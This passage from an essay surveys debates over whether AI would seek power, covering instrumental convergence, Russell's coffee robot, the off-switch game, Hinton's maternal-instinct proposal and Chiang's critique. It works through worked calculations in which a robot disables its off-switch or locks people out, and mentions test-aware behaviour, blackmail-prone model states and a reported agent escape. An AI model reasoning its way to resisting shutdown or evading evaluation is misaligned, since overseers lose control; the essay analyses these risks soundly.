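In 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed the biological side of the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argue that intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws, and no more creates a drive to dominate than those do. People connect the two because intelligence helped their primate ancestors gain rank and have offspring. AI systems have no such ancestry and did not need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

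The evidence comes from clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males have looser social ties and often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance, although males occasionally fight over access to them. LeCun and Zador infer that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

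The elephants illustrate the point well, since the two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent yet behave very differently. But the comparison shows only that an intelligent creature need not enjoy ruling. A herd of female elephants can still flatten a farmer's maize without meaning him any harm, because they are hungry and he has planted it where they eat. Most theorists who worry about superintelligence are worried about this kind of harm, done in pursuit of some other goal.

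The claim about ancestry also needs qualifying. Developers train current language models on huge amounts of human writing, in which people scheme, flatter and cling to office, and a system might pick up such habits from that writing, as Radius did from his reading. Experiments are needed to find out whether any system has done so.

LeCun and Zador did worry about other effects of AI. They expected armies to use it as a weapon and cited an estimate that it might eventually displace 47% of American jobs. They complained that fear of the Terminator distracts people from these risks. Even in the worst case, they wrote, the robots would stay under human command.

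### Patriarchy's fear of itself

Katrine Kielos-Marçal, a Swedish journalist who writes about women and economics, moved the argument from biology to society. The New Statesman ran her article, *Why men shouldn't control artificial intelligence* (Kielos-Marçal, 2024), under a subheading that called existential anxiety about AI "just patriarchy's fear of itself". In her newsletter, *Wealth of Women*, she titled the piece "Why are men so scared of robots?"

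Kielos-Marçal begins by writing that no technology has had so rich an imaginary life before it went on sale, and she asks whose stories these are. Her example is a conversation in November 2023 between Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Musk brought up killer robots, and Sunak was relieved that the monsters in the films he had seen at least had an off-switch. In a passage that Thoresson (2024) reproduces on his blog, under the title of her article, she compares deadly AI to the monsters of earlier societies, which also reflected people's anxieties. She also objects to the view of technology as an unstoppable force to which everyone must adapt, because it leaves people little say in where technology goes.

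Pinker could accept most of that diagnosis but very little of the politics. He sees the alpha male as a product of natural selection, whereas patriarchy is a social order that people can change. In Quillette's *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, an interview from after October 2023, Pinker repeats that people easily project human flaws onto intelligent systems. He also attacks an "intersectional ideology" that sorts the world into victims and oppressors by what he calls "screwball notions of race, sex, and history". Their remedies therefore differ. The title of Kielos-Marçal's article is a demand about who should control AI, while Pinker trusts engineers, regulators and the habits of open societies to keep it safe.

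In *Katherine Cross on Robots Uprising*, Cross discusses films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina*, in which artificial women rebel against the men they serve, one by withdrawing and the other by violence. Cross thinks the deeper fear of powerful men is that robots will tire of being oppressed. Unlike the men in Pinker's argument, who expect the machine to behave as they do, these men expect it to behave as their victims might. Her explanation does not depend on any effect of testosterone, and it resembles Dihal's reading of slave revolt stories as signs of a bad conscience.

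Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose parodied this argument in *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, one of a series of hoax papers they wrote to expose low standards in some academic journals. Writing as an invented scholar, they argued that straight white men fear AI will subordinate them as they have subordinated women and minorities. As a cure, they proposed filling AI with "irrationalist" knowledge and putting it in charge of humanity. The fear they describe is close to the one Cross describes in earnest. Most of the absurdity lies in the cure, and the parody mocks the argument without refuting it.

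A harder problem for the gendered versions is that men may fear AI for reasons that don't assume a domineering machine. An article in the New Statesman (2023) describes effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, as "largely male" and preoccupied with AI turning on its creators. It then explains the movement's reasoning that extinction, even if improbable, would prevent so many future lives that averting it outweighs everything else. Pinker thinks this is a bad argument, and it may be, but its faults don't depend on the sex of the people who make it.

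*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in 2026, avoids this difficulty by accusing Silicon Valley of vanity rather than projection. It accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of "super-smart men (it's always men)" who believe that AI is dangerous because their own genius produced it. This charge is close to what Cave calls the fetishisation of intelligence.

### Ends and means

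The usual reply to Pinker has two parts. Nick Bostrom named both in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* and set them out again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care about justice or about the number of paper clips. Pinker starts from nearly the same premise when he remarks that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

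The other part, instrumental convergence, concerns the means to a goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took special care, he wrote, the robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard to anyone's safety, because each of these would help it play chess. Bostrom's list of such subgoals includes preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring more resources.

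Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. A capable system has some goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. For nearly any goal, it can expect to achieve more if it keeps running and has more resources.
3. It therefore has a reason to secure both, unless something else in its goals or its situation outweighs that reason.
4. People can switch it off, and they control most of the resources.
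5. It therefore has a reason to get round people, even though it has nothing against them.

Pinker and Bostrom disagree at the second step. Pinker told Quillette that an intelligent system will pursue whatever goals people program into it, and that keeping itself in power, or even alive, "need not be among them". This is right about final goals, and Bostrom would agree. But a machine may have to keep itself running to achieve its goals, even if nobody programmed it to do so. Pinker is reassured because he finds no domination among the machine's goals, but Bostrom asks what it would do to achieve them.

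According to the argument, the system would have a reason to take over, but other reasons could outweigh it, and the system might not succeed if it tried.

### Fetching the coffee

When LeCun announced the Scientific American article on Facebook in 2019, several well-known AI researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked the others to imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. A robot that maximises its reward will press the button because, as Russell had told Vanity Fair, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

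In a milder version, the robot disables its own off-switch and leaves the human alone. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first if the switch still works.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1 = 0.90.
- If it disables the switch, at a cost of 0.01 in time and effort, it can expect 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

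So the machine disables its off switch. Its calculation includes no wish to dominate, pride, hatred or instinct for survival, and would be the same if the goal were a vaccine or a box of paper clips instead of coffee.

The robot's choice depends on the numbers. Disabling the switch is worthwhile only if the robot loses less by doing so than the risk it removes, which here is 0.10. If the chance of a switch-off were 0.5 per cent, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.995, and the robot would leave it alone. Russell said that his robot would press the button however small the chance of a switch-off, but that holds only because the robot loses nothing by pressing it in his model.

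One of LeCun's answers was that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He is right, because disabling the switch after delivery would reduce its reward by 0.01 and gain it nothing. But a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied with coffee never reaches that point. LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without adding safeguards, any more than carmakers would leave out the brakes.

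Safeguards work in the example, but only against actions the designers anticipated. If they subtract 0.50 whenever the robot touches its switch, disabling it is worth only 0.49, and the robot leaves it alone. But suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach it, and loses only 0.02 by doing so. With no penalty for locking the door, that option is worth 0.98. The designers can add a penalty, but then they have to anticipate what else the robot might do. Richard Mallah, who joined the thread, objected that there are too many such caveats to list individually, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it right.

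LeCun then told Russell that Facebook, where LeCun worked, had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks some years earlier, when the bad effects became clear. Russell took this as proof of his point, since clever people had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of users. The case supports both men, because it shows that engineers install bad goals and that they replace them when they notice. They could replace this one because the software did not resist, whereas the coffee robot would.

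Zador's objection was a subtler version of the projection critique. He saw no reason to expect that a robot would kill, even if it did protect itself. People think of killing, he argued, because it is one of the main solutions humans use, but it would be risky for the robot because other humans would retaliate. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but unnatural. An all-powerful robot could put a force field around its switch instead.

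Zador may well be right that the violence people imagine comes from their own history. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is already one of the things he wants to avoid. The robot with the kitchen door harms no one directly, but its owners have still lost control of it.

Alex Turner and colleagues studied mathematically whether self-protection is itself a strange solution in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a machine can end up in any of four states, one of which is "off", and can reach the other three only if it keeps running. If the rewards for the four states are assigned at random, "off" is the best state only a quarter of the time, so the machine does better by staying on in three cases out of four. That proportion rises as running opens up more possibilities. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for environments with suitable symmetries.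 The result supports the claim about "nearly any goal", with the large proviso that it covers perfectly optimal agents and that people don't choose a machine's goals at random.

LeCun also argued that subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But an orangutan that lives alone may have little to gain from dominating others, so its restraint does not necessarily show that subgoals are weak.

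By the end, the participants were hardly discussing dominance. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, thought the dispute came down to whether people can make a machine's goals match their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to take such an existential risk. Bengio himself worried that a person greedy for power might release a dangerous system on purpose. The later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* concludes that nobody changed their mind much.

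In 2019, LeCun ended one of his comments by saying that, until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he and the others in the debate were arguing about "the sex of angels". At the time, he could fairly say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. In July 2026, as Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment and hacked another company.

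### A robot that is unsure of its goal

The coffee robot is certain that coffee is worth 1. If a human reaches for the off switch, the robot learns only that it might fail to fetch the coffee. A person sent for coffee would probably stop and wonder whether something was wrong.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell built a model around that difference in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, shut itself down, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 probability to its plan being worth +1 to the human and a 0.4 probability to its being worth −2, while the human knows the plan's actual value and allows only good actions.

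| The robot's choice | Plan is good (0.6) | Plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Deferring is the best choice because the human will stop the plan if it is harmful and allow it if it is good. This robot leaves its off-switch working because it expects a better result, which is the same kind of reason the coffee robot had for disabling its own. If the human never errs, deferring is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could be either good or harmful.

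Sunak's off-switch is therefore some comfort if the machine has this kind of doubt. The reply to Pinker had assumed a machine that pursues a fixed goal and never questions it. Resistance to shutdown follows from that assumption combined with intelligence, not from intelligence alone. Pinker was right that there is no law that clever agents must turn ruthless. But engineers have to design the doubt into the machine. In 2019 Russell told the others, "We need to change the way we do AI," because the standard way of building it left this doubt out.

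The model's assumptions about the human matter as well. If the human judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 − 1.4*e*, which stays above zero until the human is wrong about 43% of the time. If the robot becomes 95% sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.85 and deferring is worth 0.95 − 1.05*e*, so the robot does better to ignore any human who errs more than about one time in ten. A machine that grows more confident as it learns will therefore need a better and better supervisor for deferring to remain worthwhile, and it will be dangerous if its confidence is misplaced.

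Philosophers have also questioned Bostrom's claim that an agent will protect its goals from change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If that is right, a rational machine might let people rewrite its aims. It would still have a reason to keep running for as long as it had them, so the coffee robot's reason to avoid being switched off is unaffected.

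### Bug-eyed monsters

People who worry about AI takeover were warning one another against projection well before Pinker's essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, devoted much of a 2008 paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, to the dangers of imagining AI as a kind of person. He recalled the covers of old science fiction magazines that showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently assumed that a creature with entirely different ancestors would find her attractive. Yudkowsky also wrote that an AI could have some other use for people's atoms without loving or hating them.

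Bostrom borrowed the monster in 2012. He added that the minds of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would look almost identical against the whole range of possible minds, however different they may seem.

So Pinker's charge does not apply to the theorists who did most to build the case. It may well apply to others, including Hillis, many screenwriters and anyone whose idea of the danger comes from the Terminator. People can warn against a bias and still have it, but to show that Yudkowsky or Bostrom did, a critic would have to find a step in their argument that works only if the machine has a human motive. Zador's remark about killing is the best attempt in the 2019 thread, but the argument does not depend on killing.

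### Pinker's later answers

Pinker has acknowledged that not every version of the fear casts AI as an alpha male. His *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) distinguishes the fear that machines will set out to dominate from a "newer version" in which they cause harm by accident. For instance, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town.

Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too dim to understand what its instructions meant. He sees balancing conflicting goals and understanding a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence itself, rather than extras that engineers might forget to install.

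Pinker's remark about the dim AI is hard to reconcile with his 2015 principle that intelligence and goals are separate. A good fraudster understands exactly what his victim wants without sharing the goal of providing it. A better argument is that if a machine understands what people mean, its designers can try to make doing what people mean its goal, instead of listing everything it must not do. That would help a great deal, provided that they can make the machine care and can tell whether they have.

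His point about testing is stronger. Engineers develop products bit by bit, and he notes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early twentieth century. But by his own account, engineers achieved this partly by studying accident statistics. That method requires people to survive the accidents and study them, so it would protect against a takeover only if smaller failures came first and the developers took notice.

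Some of what Pinker wrote in 2019 about the limits of AI no longer applies. He said that systems of that time could handle only problems that needed no abstract reasoning, and that none had "made a move toward taking over the lab". In a June 2022 exchange, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), he observed that nobody was using GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, to answer email or write legal briefs, and he doubted that larger versions would all avoid its blunders. A year or more later, he told Quillette that language models had become competent at language in a way he would have thought unlikely.

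Pinker's 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hardly touched on motives. Pinker warned again against imagining that a tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Aaronson defended the possibility of superintelligence rather than that idea, and imagined an artificial Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster than the real one. Pinker answered that intelligence is a set of mechanisms for particular jobs, and that even a fast Einstein would have to wait for experiments. His answer is about what a machine could do, so it would apply equally to a machine with no ego.

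The dispute resumed in September 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate and Pinker answered with an open letter. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* starts with Pinker's complaint that people treat intelligence as a quantity. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and he cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test. He compares Pinker's objection to the argument in a 2017 joke paper that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions.

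The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026) that Pinker argues in his letter that stories like the paper-clip machine confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Bostrom's machine, however, has no such desire. Pinker also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly. The dangers he takes seriously include bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that lack constraints, and the coffee robot is such an agent.

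## The proposal to give AI maternal instincts

Pinker thought that a machine would have no wish to rule unless somebody gave it one. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, thinks a capable machine will come to want control anyway. In August 2025 he said at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that engineers should build in "maternal instincts" to outweigh that wish.

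### What Hinton said

Egan's CNN report on the talk, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, gives most of the argument in Hinton's own words. Hinton said that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Technology companies hope to keep such systems submissive, but Hinton expects that to fail because a superintelligence could manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He therefore looked to the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent party steers a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby".

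In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*, Hinton blames "tech bros" for the idea that people must dominate AI. He partly agrees with the projection critics, since he too thinks a certain kind of man has brought his own idea of power to the subject. But Hinton uses this to explain the industry's remedy of dominating AI, whereas Pinker uses it to explain the fear of AI.

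Rogelberg (2025) wrote in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton wanted to give AI the qualities of "traditional femininity". Critics hold that phrase against Hinton, but it is Rogelberg's. According to Egan, Hinton mentioned social pressure on mothers as well as instinct.

Hinton repeated the idea in 2026. In Toronto, he said that AIs must care more about us than about themselves, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", as BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports. At the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October, he added a point about self-modification, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). A mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, he said, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Likewise, an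 AI that can rewrite its own code should not want to delete its concern for people.

### What an engineer would have to build

Stated without the maternal metaphor, the proposal requires a machine that can tell how people are doing, as a mother can from her baby's cry. The machine must put their welfare ahead of its other goals, and continue to do so as it learns and changes itself. Somebody must also be able to check that it does. Hinton admitted in Las Vegas that he did not know how to achieve this technically.

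His later suggestions are mostly about what an AI should read. Developers now train systems on everything and then use human feedback to suppress the bad tendencies. In Vienna, he compared this to painting over a rusty car (News.at, *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*). He would show an AI no bad behaviour until it had learned enough about good behaviour to recognise the bad. Elsewhere he asked whether you would teach your child to read from the diaries of serial killers (HuffPost, *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa*). Developers can choose and order training data, but it is unclear whether that would make a system care about people and not just understand them.

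Csaba Balogh, a researcher at Semmelweis University in Hungary, makes a more exact attempt in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026). Balogh argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. In his small simulated world, a "mother" network raises a "child" network to look after people who get thirsty. The child earns points for a task of its own, and 3 points, representing thanks, for bringing someone clean water within two steps. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child must first swap it for clean water.

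Penalizing the child for neglect, the obvious method, only raises how much its own task must be worth before it neglects the person. Suppose that, in a single choice between the two jobs, fetching the water is worth 3 points to the child and the penalty for neglect is 10. The child will fetch the water as long as its own task is worth less than 13 points, and will let the person go thirsty once the task is worth more.

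Balogh uses a veto instead. A separate measure scores every available action from 0 to 1, with higher scores for actions that lead to less harm. The child may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, or among the highest-scoring ones if none reaches 0.5. When the water is poisoned and two steps remain, handing it over scores 0. Carrying on with the task scores 0.2, because it leaves no time to help. Swapping the water scores 1, so the child would swap it even if its own task were worth a million points.

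This gives "care more about us than about themselves" the definite meaning that human welfare has priority, however strong the machine's other goals are. In one test, none of five children with the veto poisoned anybody, even when Balogh raised the reward for their own task thirtyfold. Without the veto, three of five did so at one stage, although they had learned to score the harm correctly. One child with the veto still caused avoidable harm, and Balogh reports that the test as a whole did not pass. In a later experiment, networks whose measure took future harm into account caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

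That world leaves out much of the difficulty. People gave the child its list of harms, and it read who needed what from a fixed description with 27 possible roles. Balogh leaves open whether a large language model could extract such a description from ordinary speech. He also protects the veto from the child, and has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep it. As in the coffee robot example, his formula implies that a child that can switch its mother off will sometimes do better by doing so if the thanks are worth less than about 82% as much as its own task.

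Hinton's proposal requires the machine to keep caring about people willingly, and he can cite instrumental convergence in support. If agents tend to protect their goals, as Bostrom thinks, a machine that really cared about people would have a reason to go on caring. But if engineers got the care slightly wrong, the machine would protect the flawed version just as firmly. If the philosophers who doubt that agents tend to protect their goals are right, Hinton's proposal is weaker, but the machine still has a reason to avoid being switched off.

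Checking the result is no easier. Hinton spoke at Starmus of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, in which an AI may notice that someone is evaluating it and behave well during the test.

### Whose idea of a mother?

Boran (2026) argues in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* that the image is sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural in women. Her argument is mostly about class, though the blame in the headline falls on privileged men. She writes that a small, privileged group in a few companies builds AI, and that if women replaced the men, the systems could still reflect the views of whoever can afford to build them.

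In *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré questions whether maternal instinct exists. Many mothers feel no immediate bond with a newborn, and attachment often takes time to learn. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who wrote that men selling an image of motherhood spent decades building up the idea of a ready-made instinct and called it science.

Boran's account of where the image came from could be right even if the plan worked. Conaboy's point is relevant to whether the plan would work. Hinton's only example is less reassuring if real mothers vary so much. But if parents learn to care, engineers have more reason for hope than if care came only with giving birth. National Geographic (2018) describes an experiment in which virgin female mice learned to retrieve pups within 12 hours, and males in three to five days.

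A blog post, *AI does not need "Mothers". It needs maturity* (2025), accuses Hinton of shifting responsibility from the people who built AI onto "mothers". The complaint is fair about a field that long treated ethics as a soft subject, but less fair to Hinton, who wants the builders to do the work and called in Vienna for an agency that could block dangerous chatbots, much as regulators do with medicines.

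### Care without a body

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran summarises his argument and concludes that a machine can at best simulate caring, and that a simulation guarantees nothing once the incentives change.

Hinton's plan does not obviously need a machine that feels anything. It needs one that keeps acting for people's good even when something else would benefit it more, as Balogh's child does without any hormones. There is also evidence that states resembling emotions can affect what an AI does. Zenodelic.ai's press release *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI; They're Ready for Testing* (2026) cites research by the AI developer Anthropic that found patterns for emotion concepts inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence its behaviour. *«Они начинают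 гадать на нейросетевой гуще, не зная ответа на вопрос»*, Anna Kuletskaya's column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that a pattern resembling desperation can push the model towards blackmail and that strengthening "calm" makes it less likely to cheat. Anthropic does not call these patterns real feelings. The findings weaken the claim that only a body can supply motives, but a state that can push a model towards blackmail is far from dependable care.

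Two philosophers replying to Thagard in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* raise a version of the worry that is harder to answer. They agree with him but say the chemistry is only part of the problem, because simulated emotion is strategic. A machine might act lovingly because doing so serves its goals, and stop when it no longer does.

Other researchers see biology as a model to copy. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) points out that in brains a small set of wants persistently controls a much larger cognitive system, which is roughly what Hinton hopes a maternal drive would do. Steven Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, proposes working out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce human social instincts, so that designers could build something similar. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization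 and Care* (2025) suggests that machines might come to care if they were vulnerable and mortal, as people are. The paper acknowledges that giving a machine an interest in its own survival is risky. Such an interest also fits poorly with Hinton's proposal, since he wants the machine to care more about us than about itself.

### A mother nobody can dismiss

Boran quotes Hinton's remark that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Some critics object to the idea for this reason. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his talk that he had framed the matter wrongly. She wants "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency", and says that nobody should ever have to give up their dignity.

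A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can get fed by crying, but it does not choose the food, and a loving mother will hold a screaming child still for a vaccination. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, borrows the writer Brian Christian's point that carers often override what someone wants now for that person's own good. The robot in the off-switch game behaves much like such a mother once it is confident enough in its plan to ignore a fallible human.

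Rousse also fears that machines which do everything for people would leave them passive, until hardly anything mattered to them. Babies normally grow out of their dependence, but people would not under Hinton's proposal. One of his slides in Toronto said that an AI mother would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential".

Hinton answers that people will not be able to keep control of something much cleverer than they are, because it will get round whatever they try. If he is right, people cannot have everything Li asks for once superintelligence exists. But it does not exist yet, and Hinton himself has called for a ban on developing it, so his proposal makes most sense as a fallback in case development continues.

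Emmett Shear, briefly the interim head of OpenAI, suggested at Ai4 that people should build collaborative relationships with AI instead of trying to instil values in it. But collaboration usually requires each side to have something to offer. The psychologist Alison Gopnik notes in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023) that care fits poorly with theories that base cooperation on a social contract. A newborn has nothing to bargain with, and people might have little to offer a superintelligence.

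### Along female lines

Gopnik had proposed caregiving as a model for AI two years before Hinton's talk, with people as the parents. She writes in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* (2023) that every generation has to raise intelligent beings who share its values but can also change or reject them. She thought machines that set their own goals would need a similar upbringing, but that such machines were still far off. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she regards language models as a cultural technology, built from what people already know. In her account, good parents prepare the child to decide for itself. A superintelligence that decides for itself could reject its upbringing, which is what Hinton wants to prevent.

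Her account also contains the best defence of his metaphor. The carers she lists include fathers, grandparents, babysitters and teachers, and her example of a lopsided relationship is a father with a helpless infant. In each of these relationships, the stronger party makes the weaker one's interests part of its own. On this reading, "mother" describes how a mind ranks its goals, and Hinton could have said "father" or "nurse" without changing the argument.

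Pinker's remark that AI might develop "along female lines" differs from Hinton's proposal. In the passage that Shermer quotes, Pinker's AI would have "no desire to annihilate innocents or dominate the civilization". The coffee robot has no such desire either, but it still disables its off-switch. Hinton's AI would have an additional motive, strong enough to override the reasoning that leads the robot to do this.

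Taken literally, Pinker and Hinton both replace the ambitious male with a female stereotype. Pinker's is a woman who wants no power, and Hinton's is a woman who wants little for herself. Real mothers can be aggressive and selective in their care. A mother rat will fight to defend her pups, and a ewe rejects lambs that are not her own. Hinton's proposal requires some of that aggression, since he told his Toronto audience that only caring AIs would protect people from rogue ones. Selective care is more of a problem for his proposal, because an AI that one company or army had raised to love its own people might be dangerous to everybody else.

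Calling the mother a structure does not entirely remove the stereotype. Feminist critics object to the expectation that a carer should put herself last, and Hinton's design keeps that expectation whatever the machine's sex. Gopnik asked in 2023 whether anyone wants "robot Stepford Wives who suppress their own goals". Hinton cannot easily reply that a machine has no interests to sacrifice, because he thinks some AI systems may already be conscious, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

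## The argument that superintelligence is capitalism in disguise

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argued that technologists who imagine a ruthless superintelligence are unknowingly describing their own companies. He attributed the fear of a takeover to the way technology companies do business, rather than to male psychology, as Pinker did. Kielos-Marçal later made a similar argument about patriarchy instead of capitalism.

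### The strawberry picker

Chiang starts from a story that Elon Musk told Vanity Fair. An AI built to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them, and eventually decides that the best way to do so is to destroy civilisation and cover the planet in strawberry fields. The story is a version of Bostrom's paper-clip thought experiment. Chiang asks why so many technologists take seriously a scenario that most people find absurd. He answers that they are used to companies that behave this way. The strawberry picker grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly, which is what "every tech startup wishes it could do".

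Chiang supports the comparison with examples from the technology industry. Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things". When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang compares the AI in the story, which nobody can switch off, to an industry that has treated the internet as beyond any government's reach since John Perry Barlow's manifesto of 1996.

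The essay's argument depends on what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition. Chiang used to find it odd that an AI could solve problems no human could, yet fail to evaluate whether its plan was a good idea, as almost any adult would. Then he realised that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them are presumably capable of it, but he thinks capitalism erodes this capacity by making them replace their own idea of what is good with "whatever the market decides".

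Chiang concludes that Silicon Valley's capitalists "have unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He doesn't accuse them of bad faith. If the warnings were meant to distract people from what Facebook does with their data, he would expect Mark Zuckerberg to issue the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang ends by asking companies to show some insight and rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it.

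### Three claims in one essay

The essay contains a claim about billionaires, a claim about firms and a claim about priorities, and they need different evidence.

- **Billionaires.** Men like Bill Gates and Elon Musk assume that a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves.
- **Firms.** Companies already pursue a single measure, such as market share, at other people's expense, and nothing in their makeup leads them to question it.
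- **Priorities.** The power of Google, Facebook and Amazon is a greater danger than a superintelligent machine.

Only the claim about billionaires is a projection critique, and Chiang's example counts against it. Facebook is one of his main cases of corporate ruthlessness. If ruthless people project their ruthlessness onto machines, Zuckerberg should have been among the most frightened, but he was complacent. Chiang uses that complacency to show that the fear is sincere, but doesn't address the problem it poses for his explanation of the fear's source.

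He also argues, briefly, that the notion of superintelligence is so vague that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems too abstract for anyone to understand. If that were right, the strawberry picker would be an arbitrary choice. But instrumental convergence applies to the mathematician too, because it could prove more theorems with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off.

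Chiang returned to the subject on Ezra Klein's podcast in 2021. NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports that someone had asked him whether people should fear superintelligent, self-replicating AI. In the transcript reproduced in the Kottke blog's *Ted Chiang*, he says that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism". He asks listeners to imagine the whole world run rather like Denmark, with universal health care and child care, and perhaps a basic income. He thinks they would then worry much less about new technology, because they mostly fear that companies will use it to lay people off.

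This diagnosis differs from the one in the 2017 essay, where Chiang thought the billionaires were afraid of a monster they had made up. The workers of 2021 are afraid of something real, and their only mistake is to blame the technology for what employers do with it. The Danish example answers their fear well, but it does little to answer the fear of a takeover, because a generous welfare state would not protect anyone from the strawberry picker.

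### Stars and fusion power

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He began by agreeing that superintelligence and capitalism are alike. Evolution optimises for reproduction, politics for electability and capitalism for money. A superintelligence would be another inhuman optimiser, so it would resemble a corporation in some ways. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, Alexander writes, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He expects that a superintelligence would likewise understand human values without being motivated by them.

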